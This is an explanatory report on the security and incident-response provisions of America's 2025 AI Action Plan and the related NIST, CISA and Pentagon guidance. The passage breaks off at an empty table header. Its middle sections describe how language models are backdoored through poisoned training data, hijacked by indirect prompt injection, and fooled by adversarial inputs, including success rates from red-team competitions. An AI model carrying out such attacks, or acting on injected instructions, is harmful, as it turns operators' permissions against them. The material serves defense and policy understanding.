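# Secure-by-design AI and federal AI incident response in America's 2025 AI Action Plan

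## What the plan says about AI security and incidents

On 23 July 2025, the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a policy document on artificial intelligence (AI) for US federal agencies. It recommends over 90 actions, according to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. The plan groups them under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the actions concern growth, such as faster permits for data centers, a larger electric grid, chip manufacturing and exports.

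Under the last three headings of the infrastructure pillar, the White House recommended ways to protect AI systems against attack and prepare for their failure. A product is secure by design when its makers build security in from the start instead of adding it after release. Incident response means detecting a failure or intrusion, containing it and restoring service.

### Who wrote the plan and whom it binds

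President Trump commissioned the plan in his first week back in office, through Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025. According to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he gave three advisers 180 days to produce it: his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio held those posts in July 2025, and their names appear under the plan's introduction. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* credits the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy with developing the text and names Dean Ball, then an adviser there, as the primary staff drafter.

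The plan is not law. Its three signatories called its contents "policy recommendations", and the law firm McDermott, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, called them nonbinding policy goals. The plan does not require companies to do anything, and agencies don't have to act on it until an official with the authority to do so issues a guideline, amends a procedure or writes a standard.

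Agencies do sometimes carry out the plan's recommendations. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) renamed its AI consortium and changed the consortium's scope as a result of a recommendation in the plan, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. But even a recommendation that an agency has carried out may bind nobody, because much of what NIST publishes is voluntary by design. The White House has other instruments when it wants something firmer. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which "directs agencies" to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan contains no such command. Its force is political, because agency heads who serve at the president's pleasure have good reason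 to follow a text that his closest advisers signed.

### The agencies and the basic terms

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Defense (DOD) do much of the work under the three headings. Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems, defend their networks. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. Its page *Super intelligence* lists research, testing, voluntary guidelines and support for voluntary international standards among NIST's tasks.

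The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their models could threaten national security, especially through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, runs the White House office for cybersecurity policy.

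Four terms recur. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. Federal cybersecurity law defines an incident as an event that endangers information or an information system, or breaks the rules protecting them. A playbook is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and in what order, once an incident begins. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or networks, often over many steps and with little supervision.

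The plan does not define "AI incident" or mention AI agents under any of the three headings. The legal definition of an incident was written for ordinary computer systems. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI agent can also be the source of the problem.

### Eight recommended actions

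Under the first of the three headings, on critical infrastructure, the plan says that AI will help both attackers and defenders as it gets better at writing software. Many operators of critical infrastructure have little money for security, and the White House expected AI tools to help them keep up. But every AI system an operator installs also gives attackers a new target. The second heading, on secure-by-design technology, covers AI systems the government itself relies on, and the third covers incident response.

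| Heading | Recommended action | Lead agency | Product expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information on AI security threats across infrastructure sectors | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | A standing center |
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Advise private companies on how to remedy and respond to vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI | DHS | Guidance, with updates |
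| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Pass known AI vulnerabilities from federal agencies to the private sector, as appropriate, using existing channels | None named | A consolidated sharing process |
| Secure-by-design AI | Continue to refine DOD's Responsible AI and Generative AI Frameworks, Roadmaps and Toolkits | DOD, with NIST and ODNI | Revised documents |
| Secure-by-design AI | Publish a standard on AI assurance under Intelligence Community Directive 505 | ODNI, in consultation with DOD and CAISI | A standard for the intelligence agencies |
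| AI incident response | Work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that the standards, frameworks, best practices and equipment of incident response teams take account of AI | NIST, including CAISI | Standards, frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities |
| AI incident response | Amend CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks to cover AI systems, and require security chiefs to consult AI officers, privacy officials, CAISI and others | None named | Revised CISA playbooks, then revised playbooks in each agency |
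| AI incident response | Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information as part of the work on Executive Order 14306 | DOD, DHS and ODNI, in coordination with four White House offices | No separate product named |

An information sharing and analysis center is a body through which organizations, usually in one industry, warn each other of threats. The AI-ISAC would instead serve many industries and specialize in one technology. AI assurance is the testing, documentation and monitoring that justify confidence in a system. The equipment in the NIST action includes "fly-away kits", portable sets of tools that responders carry to the site of an incident. Trump had signed Executive Order 14306, on cybersecurity, the month before.

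Two of the eight actions, revising the playbooks and sharing vulnerabilities with private companies, have no lead agency. This matters less for the playbooks, since they are CISA's own documents and nobody else could sensibly revise them. It is a bigger problem for vulnerability sharing, because any agency may discover a weakness in an AI system and the White House did not name one to collect the findings, decide what to release, or take responsibility if nothing reaches the companies.

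None of the eight recommendations has a deadline or a budget. Elsewhere in the plan, a recommendation on AI testing does set a schedule, calling for CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year. The plan gives no opening date, staffing estimate or funding source for the AI-ISAC, so an agency that had done nothing would not have missed a target.

The actions also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An outsider can see whether a center has opened, a standard has been published or a playbook has been amended. Actions worded as "continue to refine" or "encourage" are harder to check because almost any activity would satisfy them.

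CAISI takes part in four of the eight actions, as a partner, as an adviser or within NIST's lead role. That is a lot of work for one center inside a standards agency, and the plan also gives it model evaluations to run under other headings.

The most demanding sentence under the three headings is in the paragraph that introduces critical infrastructure, before the list of actions. There the plan says that all use of AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications "should entail" secure-by-design, robust and resilient systems. These systems would detect shifts in performance and alert operators to attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. On a plain reading, this covers private hospitals and utilities as well as federal agencies. Yet the three actions that follow deal only with guidance and information sharing, and the plan sets no consequence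 for an operator that ignores the sentence.

The plan's secure-by-design section has a similar gap between its introduction and its actions. In the introduction, the White House accepts a responsibility to protect the AI systems the government relies on, "particularly for national security applications", but it assigns both actions to defense and intelligence agencies. A civilian agency that uses AI to process benefit claims, for example, gets no secure-by-design task, although it would have to update its playbook.

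The stated aim of the incident response section is to limit damage to critical services or infrastructure "if systems fail", a phrase that also covers failures no attacker caused. The White House wanted AI added to existing incident response doctrine in both the public and private sectors, and did not propose a separate regime. Agencies therefore do not have to build a new system, and AI incidents fall under the categories of ordinary cybersecurity.

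### Research into why AI systems fail

Related actions appear on pages 9 and 10, in the innovation pillar. The main one is a technology development program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would advance three fields. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the input and the output. AI control is the search for ways to keep a system within set limits even when it behaves unexpectedly. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone feeds it inputs designed to mislead it.

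The White House argued that breakthroughs in these fields would let the government make fuller use of AI. It reasoned that engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes any one system's behavior hard to predict. That unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense or in other settings where lives are at stake.

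The plan supports research into AI interpretability, control and robustness so that AI can be used more widely. Interpretability and control would be worth pursuing even without attackers, because a model may be unpredictable when nobody has tampered with it. The plan does not link its incident response actions to this research, although a team investigating a failed system would also struggle to explain why the model behaved as it did.

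Two smaller actions accompany the DARPA program. One would make the same three fields a priority in the next national strategic plan for AI research. The other is a hackathon where several agencies and academic partners would invite researchers from American universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security vulnerabilities. The plan sets no date or budget for either.

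### What the plan took over from earlier policy

CISA used the phrase "secure by design" before it appeared in the plan. In April 2023, CISA and partner agencies in the U.S. and abroad published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, urging software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving buyers to fix weak products. That November, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applied the idea to AI in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for companies and government to voluntarily share information with each other about AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

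NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, in January 2023. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 that October. It directed the government to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and the plan says it had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". The plan keeps the NIST framework but recommends that NIST delete its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

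Like this earlier work, the plan's security text calls for security from the start, attention to attacks specific to AI, and voluntary information sharing. How much of the text derives from that work can only be inferred, because the only footnote under the three headings cites Executive Order 14306. CISA aimed its campaign at companies that sell software, while the plan assigns its two secure-by-design actions to DOD and ODNI and gives CISA no role in either.

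### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

Federal documents from late 2026 onward use a different vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the White House published the same evening. News reports and a NIST notice both give its number as 14434. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites the order at volume 91, page 63129 of the Federal Register.

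Agencies must now write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The White House said the new name better conveys what the technology can do, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times gave another motive in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which was to improve the technology's standing with a public that had grown hostile to it.

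Only the wording changes. In the order, SI has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes that definition as covering a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This would seem to include spam filters. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable than any human, and a reader who assumes that meaning in a federal document will misunderstand it.

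A substantive change could still come, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. Existing documents need not change, so the plan keeps its title, although *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, in The Vanguard USA, already calls it the "2025 SI Action Plan".

CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's page on the center describes much the same work as before. News reports were using the new name by 12 October 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published that day, relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House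 official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

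## How AI systems are attacked and what secure design can do

An intruder can get into an AI system through a stolen password or an outdated server, as with any other software. In the plan, the White House was also worried about attacks through the data a model learns from or the inputs it receives. It named data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks. It did not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, although AI agents are especially vulnerable to it.

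Four months before the plan, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its reference work on these attacks, numbered AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. The goal may be to make a system useless (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or extract information from it (privacy). For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the developer's safeguards. It doesn't cover design flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an attacker.

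| Attack | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong | What a defender can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | The model gets worse at everything, or fails only on inputs the attacker has chosen | Routine tests reveal a general drop in accuracy but usually miss a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples | The input to a finished model | The model misreads something a person would recognize | Often only the wrong answer, sometimes preceded by many similar queries |
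| Privacy attacks | Queries to a finished model | The answers give away training data or details of the model | An unusual number or pattern of queries, while the system keeps working |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, email or web page that the model will read | The model carries out the attacker's instructions | Actions or data transfers that the user's task did not require |

### Poisoned training data

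A model learns from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change what it learns. In the cruder kind of poisoning, the attacker adds enough bad data to make the model less accurate overall, so developers tend to notice. A backdoor is much harder to find. The attacker trains the model to behave in a chosen way when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a small mark on an image. Without the trigger the model works normally, and testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to try it.

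The NIST taxonomy includes a case that directly concerns critical infrastructure. Some plants use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept such readings and miss a real attack later.

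Few poisoning attacks are on record outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over the training. Those Vassilev and colleagues list involved systems that kept learning from the public after release. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users, and spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

Large language models learn mostly from text on the public web, which outsiders can alter. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model. If so, bigger models would be safer, because they train on more text.

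Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

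At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. By the end of training, the increases exceeded 200. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

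The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

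It is unclear how far these results carry over to the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The gibberish backdoor was fairly harmless, chosen because it is easy to measure, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Even so, developers can no longer assume that a training set is safe because it is enormous. Screening is also difficult, because a filter would have to find 250 bad documents in the equivalent of about 155 million.

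### Adversarial examples and the price of robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The change may be too small for a person to see, or it may look harmless. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. The attacker doesn't always need to know how the model works internally. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries in most cases, and that an attack built against one model often works on another.

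Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service used by several state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits. In another case from the taxonomy, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images.

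The best-known defense is adversarial training. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In adversarial training, it tries to reduce the loss that remains after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to each input:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

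Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, θ is the set of parameters and L is the loss. The attacker's change is δ, limited in size to ε. The developer looks for parameters that keep the average loss low even when the attacker always picks the worst permitted change.

Adversarial training protects only against the changes that the developer allowed for. A sticker on a sign may change the image by more than ε, and even within that limit the developer has to search for the worst change and may not find it. Text is harder to protect because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change. Swapping one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewording it completely may preserve the meaning. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

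Two other defenses can prove mathematically that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer. Randomized smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input, typically gives that proof for only some inputs. Formal verification, which analyzes the network itself, is hard to use on large models because it takes so much computation.

Many other defenses have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defenses by designing a new attack for each. They note that much of modern cryptography comes with proofs of security under stated conditions, while the widely used machine learning algorithms have no such proofs. Developers therefore adopt defenses because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may show that they don't.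 Building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is still an open problem.

### Attacks on privacy

In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model and draws conclusions from its answers. The attacker may try to reconstruct records from the training data, learn general facts about that data, or copy the model itself. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. That alone can reveal something sensitive, for instance if the model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease.

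The simplest form of membership inference relies on the fact that a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has seen before. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it falls below some threshold. Researchers often score such attacks by their advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly identifies as training records. The advantage is zero for random guessing and one for a perfect attack.

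However, a single score can hide important differences between attacks. Suppose one attack flags 60% of the training records and 50% of the others, and another flags 10% and 0.1%. Both have an advantage of about 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, only about 55% of the records flagged by the first attack were in the training set, compared with 99% for the second. The second attack finds fewer people, but it is worse for them because it is almost always right about the records it flags.

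Differential privacy is the main formal defense. The developer adds measured noise during training so that no single record can change the result by much, and a parameter, also written ε but unrelated to the one above, sets how much influence remains. In the strictest version, the attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. A small ε gives strong protection, but the added noise reduces accuracy, so organizations often choose a large one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. In the strict formula, that makes the factor about 330 million, which guarantees almost no protection. Actual protection may be much better because such bounds describe the worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing it with simulated attacks. Differential privacy protects only the training data, so it does not stop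 someone from copying the model.

### Prompt injection and hijacked agents

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which words are commands. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, while in an indirect one, the attacker leaves them in an email, a document or a code repository for the model to read. A model that only writes summaries might then write a false one, but an agent can send files or run programs with its owner's permissions, so the attacker can use those permissions too.

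Prompt injection was already known when the White House wrote the plan, since the NIST taxonomy lists it under all four attacker goals (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse). The plan's list consists of examples, so an agency could reasonably treat prompt injection as covered. According to the National Law Review, federal agency guidance from October 2026 treats an action caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as "instructed", which separates hijacked agents from those that exceed their instructions unprompted.

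The largest recent tests have been public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer in 41 scenarios. Of the 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An organization can therefore reduce its risk considerably, but not eliminate it, by choosing the right model.

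Attackers did better in an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the goal was to make the agent take a prohibited action (36.8% compared with 4.2%). On a selected set of the contest's attacks, most models failed on nearly all the targeted behaviors within ten queries. The two contests used different scenarios and models, so the lower rates in the later one do not necessarily mean agents had become safer.

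Low success rates can mislead because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance over 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. At 0.5%, the rate for the best model, it is still about 92%. To reduce it to 1%, a developer would have to lower the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 50,000.

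Real attempts are not independent. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a trick that the model always resists, while one who learns from each failure will succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Five hundred attempts on a single organization might also attract attention, but an attacker can avoid that by sending one email to each of 500 organizations.

Developers have tried to block injections with filters and special training, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger attacks that were adapted to such defenses and got past them.

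### Why flaws in a model are hard to patch

A programmer can usually trace a bug in ordinary software to particular lines of code, correct them, test the fix and send it to every customer. An AI model's behavior arises from billions of parameters acting together, so there is seldom a line to correct. A developer can train the model further on the input that fooled it, but a slightly different input may still fool it, and the extra training may change its behavior on unrelated tasks.

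Developers can repair a model that contains a backdoor by retraining it or removing some of its parameters, but only once they know the backdoor is there. One study in the NIST taxonomy showed that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Many detection methods assume a fixed trigger, so a trigger that changes with the input can defeat them. The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive. A hospital or federal agency that licenses a model from a supplier can't do this because it has neither the data nor the means to train a replacement.

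Some AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software bugs. If an agent leaks files because its software gave it access to the wrong folder, a programmer can quickly fix the permission. Flaws in what the model has learned are harder to fix, so operators often have to limit the damage while the flaw remains.

### What secure design means for a model

Much of secure design for AI therefore concerns the system around the model, beginning with data provenance. This means recording where training data came from and who has changed it, and checking that nobody has tampered with the stored copy. If a model later misbehaves, investigators can use the record to trace the bad data and see which other models were trained on it. They cannot easily reconstruct such a record years later. However, provenance will not show that a web page was malicious when the developer collected it.

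Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts incoming mail does not need permission to send any, and without that permission, an injected command to forward confidential messages will fail even if it fools the model. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because an agent may discover partway through a task that it needs another database or tool. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposed NIST project on this problem. NIST suggested giving each agent its own identity instead of shared credentials, and asked whether an agent's permissions should change as it works. Separate identities would also help investigators establish which agent did what.

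An operator can detect the shifts in performance the plan mentions by recording how a model normally behaves and investigating when its accuracy, its typical errors or the queries it receives change. General poisoning would show up this way, but a backdoor would not until someone used the trigger. An alarm may also have an innocent cause. A model that forecasts electricity demand, for example, will do worse in an unusual winter. For an agent, it makes more sense to watch its actions, such as the files it opens and the addresses it contacts.

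A fallback is the earlier version, simpler program or trained staff that takes over when the operator switches the AI off. The operator has to test it in advance, because people lose practice at work that a machine has been doing for them. Fallbacks are useful whether or not an attacker caused the failure, so an operator who doesn't yet know why a system is failing can switch to one while the agency's incident responders find out.

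Supporters of secure design argue that AI should not repeat the history of ordinary software. Many agencies are only beginning to use AI agents, and it is cheaper to limit permissions, set up logs and record data sources now than to rebuild systems that thousands of people already depend on. The case for starting early is clearest for recording data sources.

Engineers already knew how to prevent many common software bugs, and companies often chose not to spend the money. But no one knows how to make an AI model reliably robust, so pressure on developers cannot produce the same result. Early attention to security is still worthwhile because it can reduce the harm a fooled model does. However, the plan calls for "robust" systems in all safety-critical uses, which no supplier can promise today. An operator who takes "secure by design" as a guarantee may give a model more access than is safe.

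### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is working on two sets of guidelines that would turn these principles into tasks for security staff. Neither was finished by late 2026. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used guide to managing cybersecurity risk. The framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile adds AI-specific considerations and suggested priorities to each detailed outcome under those functions. It covers language models, predictive systems and agents.

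NIST divided the preliminary draft into three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the attacks described above. The draft is not binding, but according to a Mondaq article, regulators and plaintiffs might use it to judge whether an organization had taken reasonable care.

Public comment on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

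The second set of guidelines could have more practical effect on federal agencies. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy controls, from which agencies already have to choose protections for their information systems. A control overlay adapts the catalog to a particular kind of system by stating which controls apply and how to carry them out. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses:

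- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and renamed the project on 20 October 2026. The newest text on the project page that day was still an outline from January, which covered only predictive AI, such as spam filters and fraud detectors. NIST (2026) described the outline as a discussion draft whose contents would go into two later reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. The project therefore gives agencies that want to protect an AI agent against prompt injection only the concept paper and a description of the intended use.

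### The five-country guidance on AI agents

The security agencies gave more immediate advice to organizations already using agents. On 1 May 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance on AI agents from these five countries, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

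The agencies told organizations to assume an agent may behave unexpectedly, at least until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They recommended "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. Reversibility means being able to undo what an agent has done. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), they also advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

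This is stricter than anything under the plan's three security headings, and it fits poorly with the White House's hope that AI would soon help defend power grids and water systems. A utility that followed the advice could let an agent summarize security bulletins but could not give it unrestricted access to the control network. The precaution makes sense given the competition results, and because it addresses unexpected behavior of any kind, it also protects against agents that go wrong without an attacker.

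The guidance is advisory and carries no penalties, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow. Its *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) urges clients to start keeping records that show how they have reduced the risks.

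## Secure AI for defense and intelligence agencies

The plan's two secure-by-design actions concern AI guides that the Department of Defense had already written and a new assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. Congress has since passed binding rules on some of the same topics, and the Pentagon has adopted an AI strategy that prioritizes speed.

### The Pentagon's AI toolkits

The plan does not name the frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits to be refined, but two toolkits clearly fit. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its Responsible AI Toolkit on 14 November 2023. The toolkit is part of a 2022 strategy and implementation pathway, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). That pathway is probably one of the roadmaps. A version of the toolkit for generative AI followed in December 2024. It turns an earlier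 memo on the risks of generative AI into assessments and tools for project leaders, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

The Responsible AI Toolkit is meant to put into practice the five ethical principles that the Department adopted in February 2020. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) sets them out: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means the Department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, and "governable" means people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Security comes under "reliable", together with safety and effectiveness.

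A program office, the team that buys or builds a system, works through six steps whose initials spell SHIELD:

1. Set foundations. The team describes the intended use, works out which laws and policies apply, and writes down what could go wrong.
2. Hone operationalizations. It turns the principles and concerns into requirements that someone can measure.
3. Improve and innovate. It uses technical tools to reduce the problems it has found.
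4. Evaluate status. It checks whether the system now meets the requirements.
5. Log for traceability. It records what it did and why.
6. Detect through continuous monitoring. It watches for new problems once the system is in use.

In the second step, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* has the team ask whether every requirement, concern and planned fix has a suitable assessment method and a benchmark for success and failure. The toolkit also sorts questions by role, so a program manager, a model developer and a tester each see the ones relevant to their work. Cybersecurity and privacy staff are among the experts who support the team.

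For the technical work, CDAO offers a list of more than 70 tools, most of them standard open-source software. CDAO does not endorse these open-source tools, and a program office must still put them through the normal approval process. CDAO's process as a whole is voluntary, according to its website.

Security checks are generally the ones that would not matter if nobody wanted to harm the system, such as looking for poisoned training data. Testing a model in fog is a reliability check, and comparing its error rates across groups of people is an ethical one. Monitoring serves more than one of these purposes.

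The questions in the second step are general enough to apply to all three kinds of check. This makes the toolkit flexible, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the concerns the team listed at the start. A team with no security specialist could carefully measure bias and accuracy but overlook a hidden backdoor.

### The 2026 strategy

The administration began calling the Department of Defense the Department of War in 2025. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He cited the plan and ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He launched seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for battle management and another that gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. He also told CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release.

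The memo does not mention the Responsible AI Toolkit, but Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that "equitable AI" was over and that "responsible AI" now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the Department. Security is more prominent in his definition than in the 2020 principles, and the concern with bias is gone.

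The toolkit appears to have survived under a new name. In September 2025, CDAO called it the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit" on one site. In February 2026, after the strategy came out, CDAO still had a "Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit" on another. By August, that second site described an "AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit" instead. CDAO had kept most of the old description word for word, along with an image file named "rai-toolkit-logo". It had removed the phrase "ethical considerations" but kept the AI Ethical Principles.

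The change was still incomplete in July, when CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asked offices whether they were making effective use of the "Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit". A new name and a shorter description might count as the refinement the White House asked for, but they do not improve the toolkit's security checks.

### Security rules in the 2026 defense law

Congress was more specific than the White House. The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, took effect on 18 December 2025 and has three sections on the security and testing of military AI.

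| Section | What the Department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
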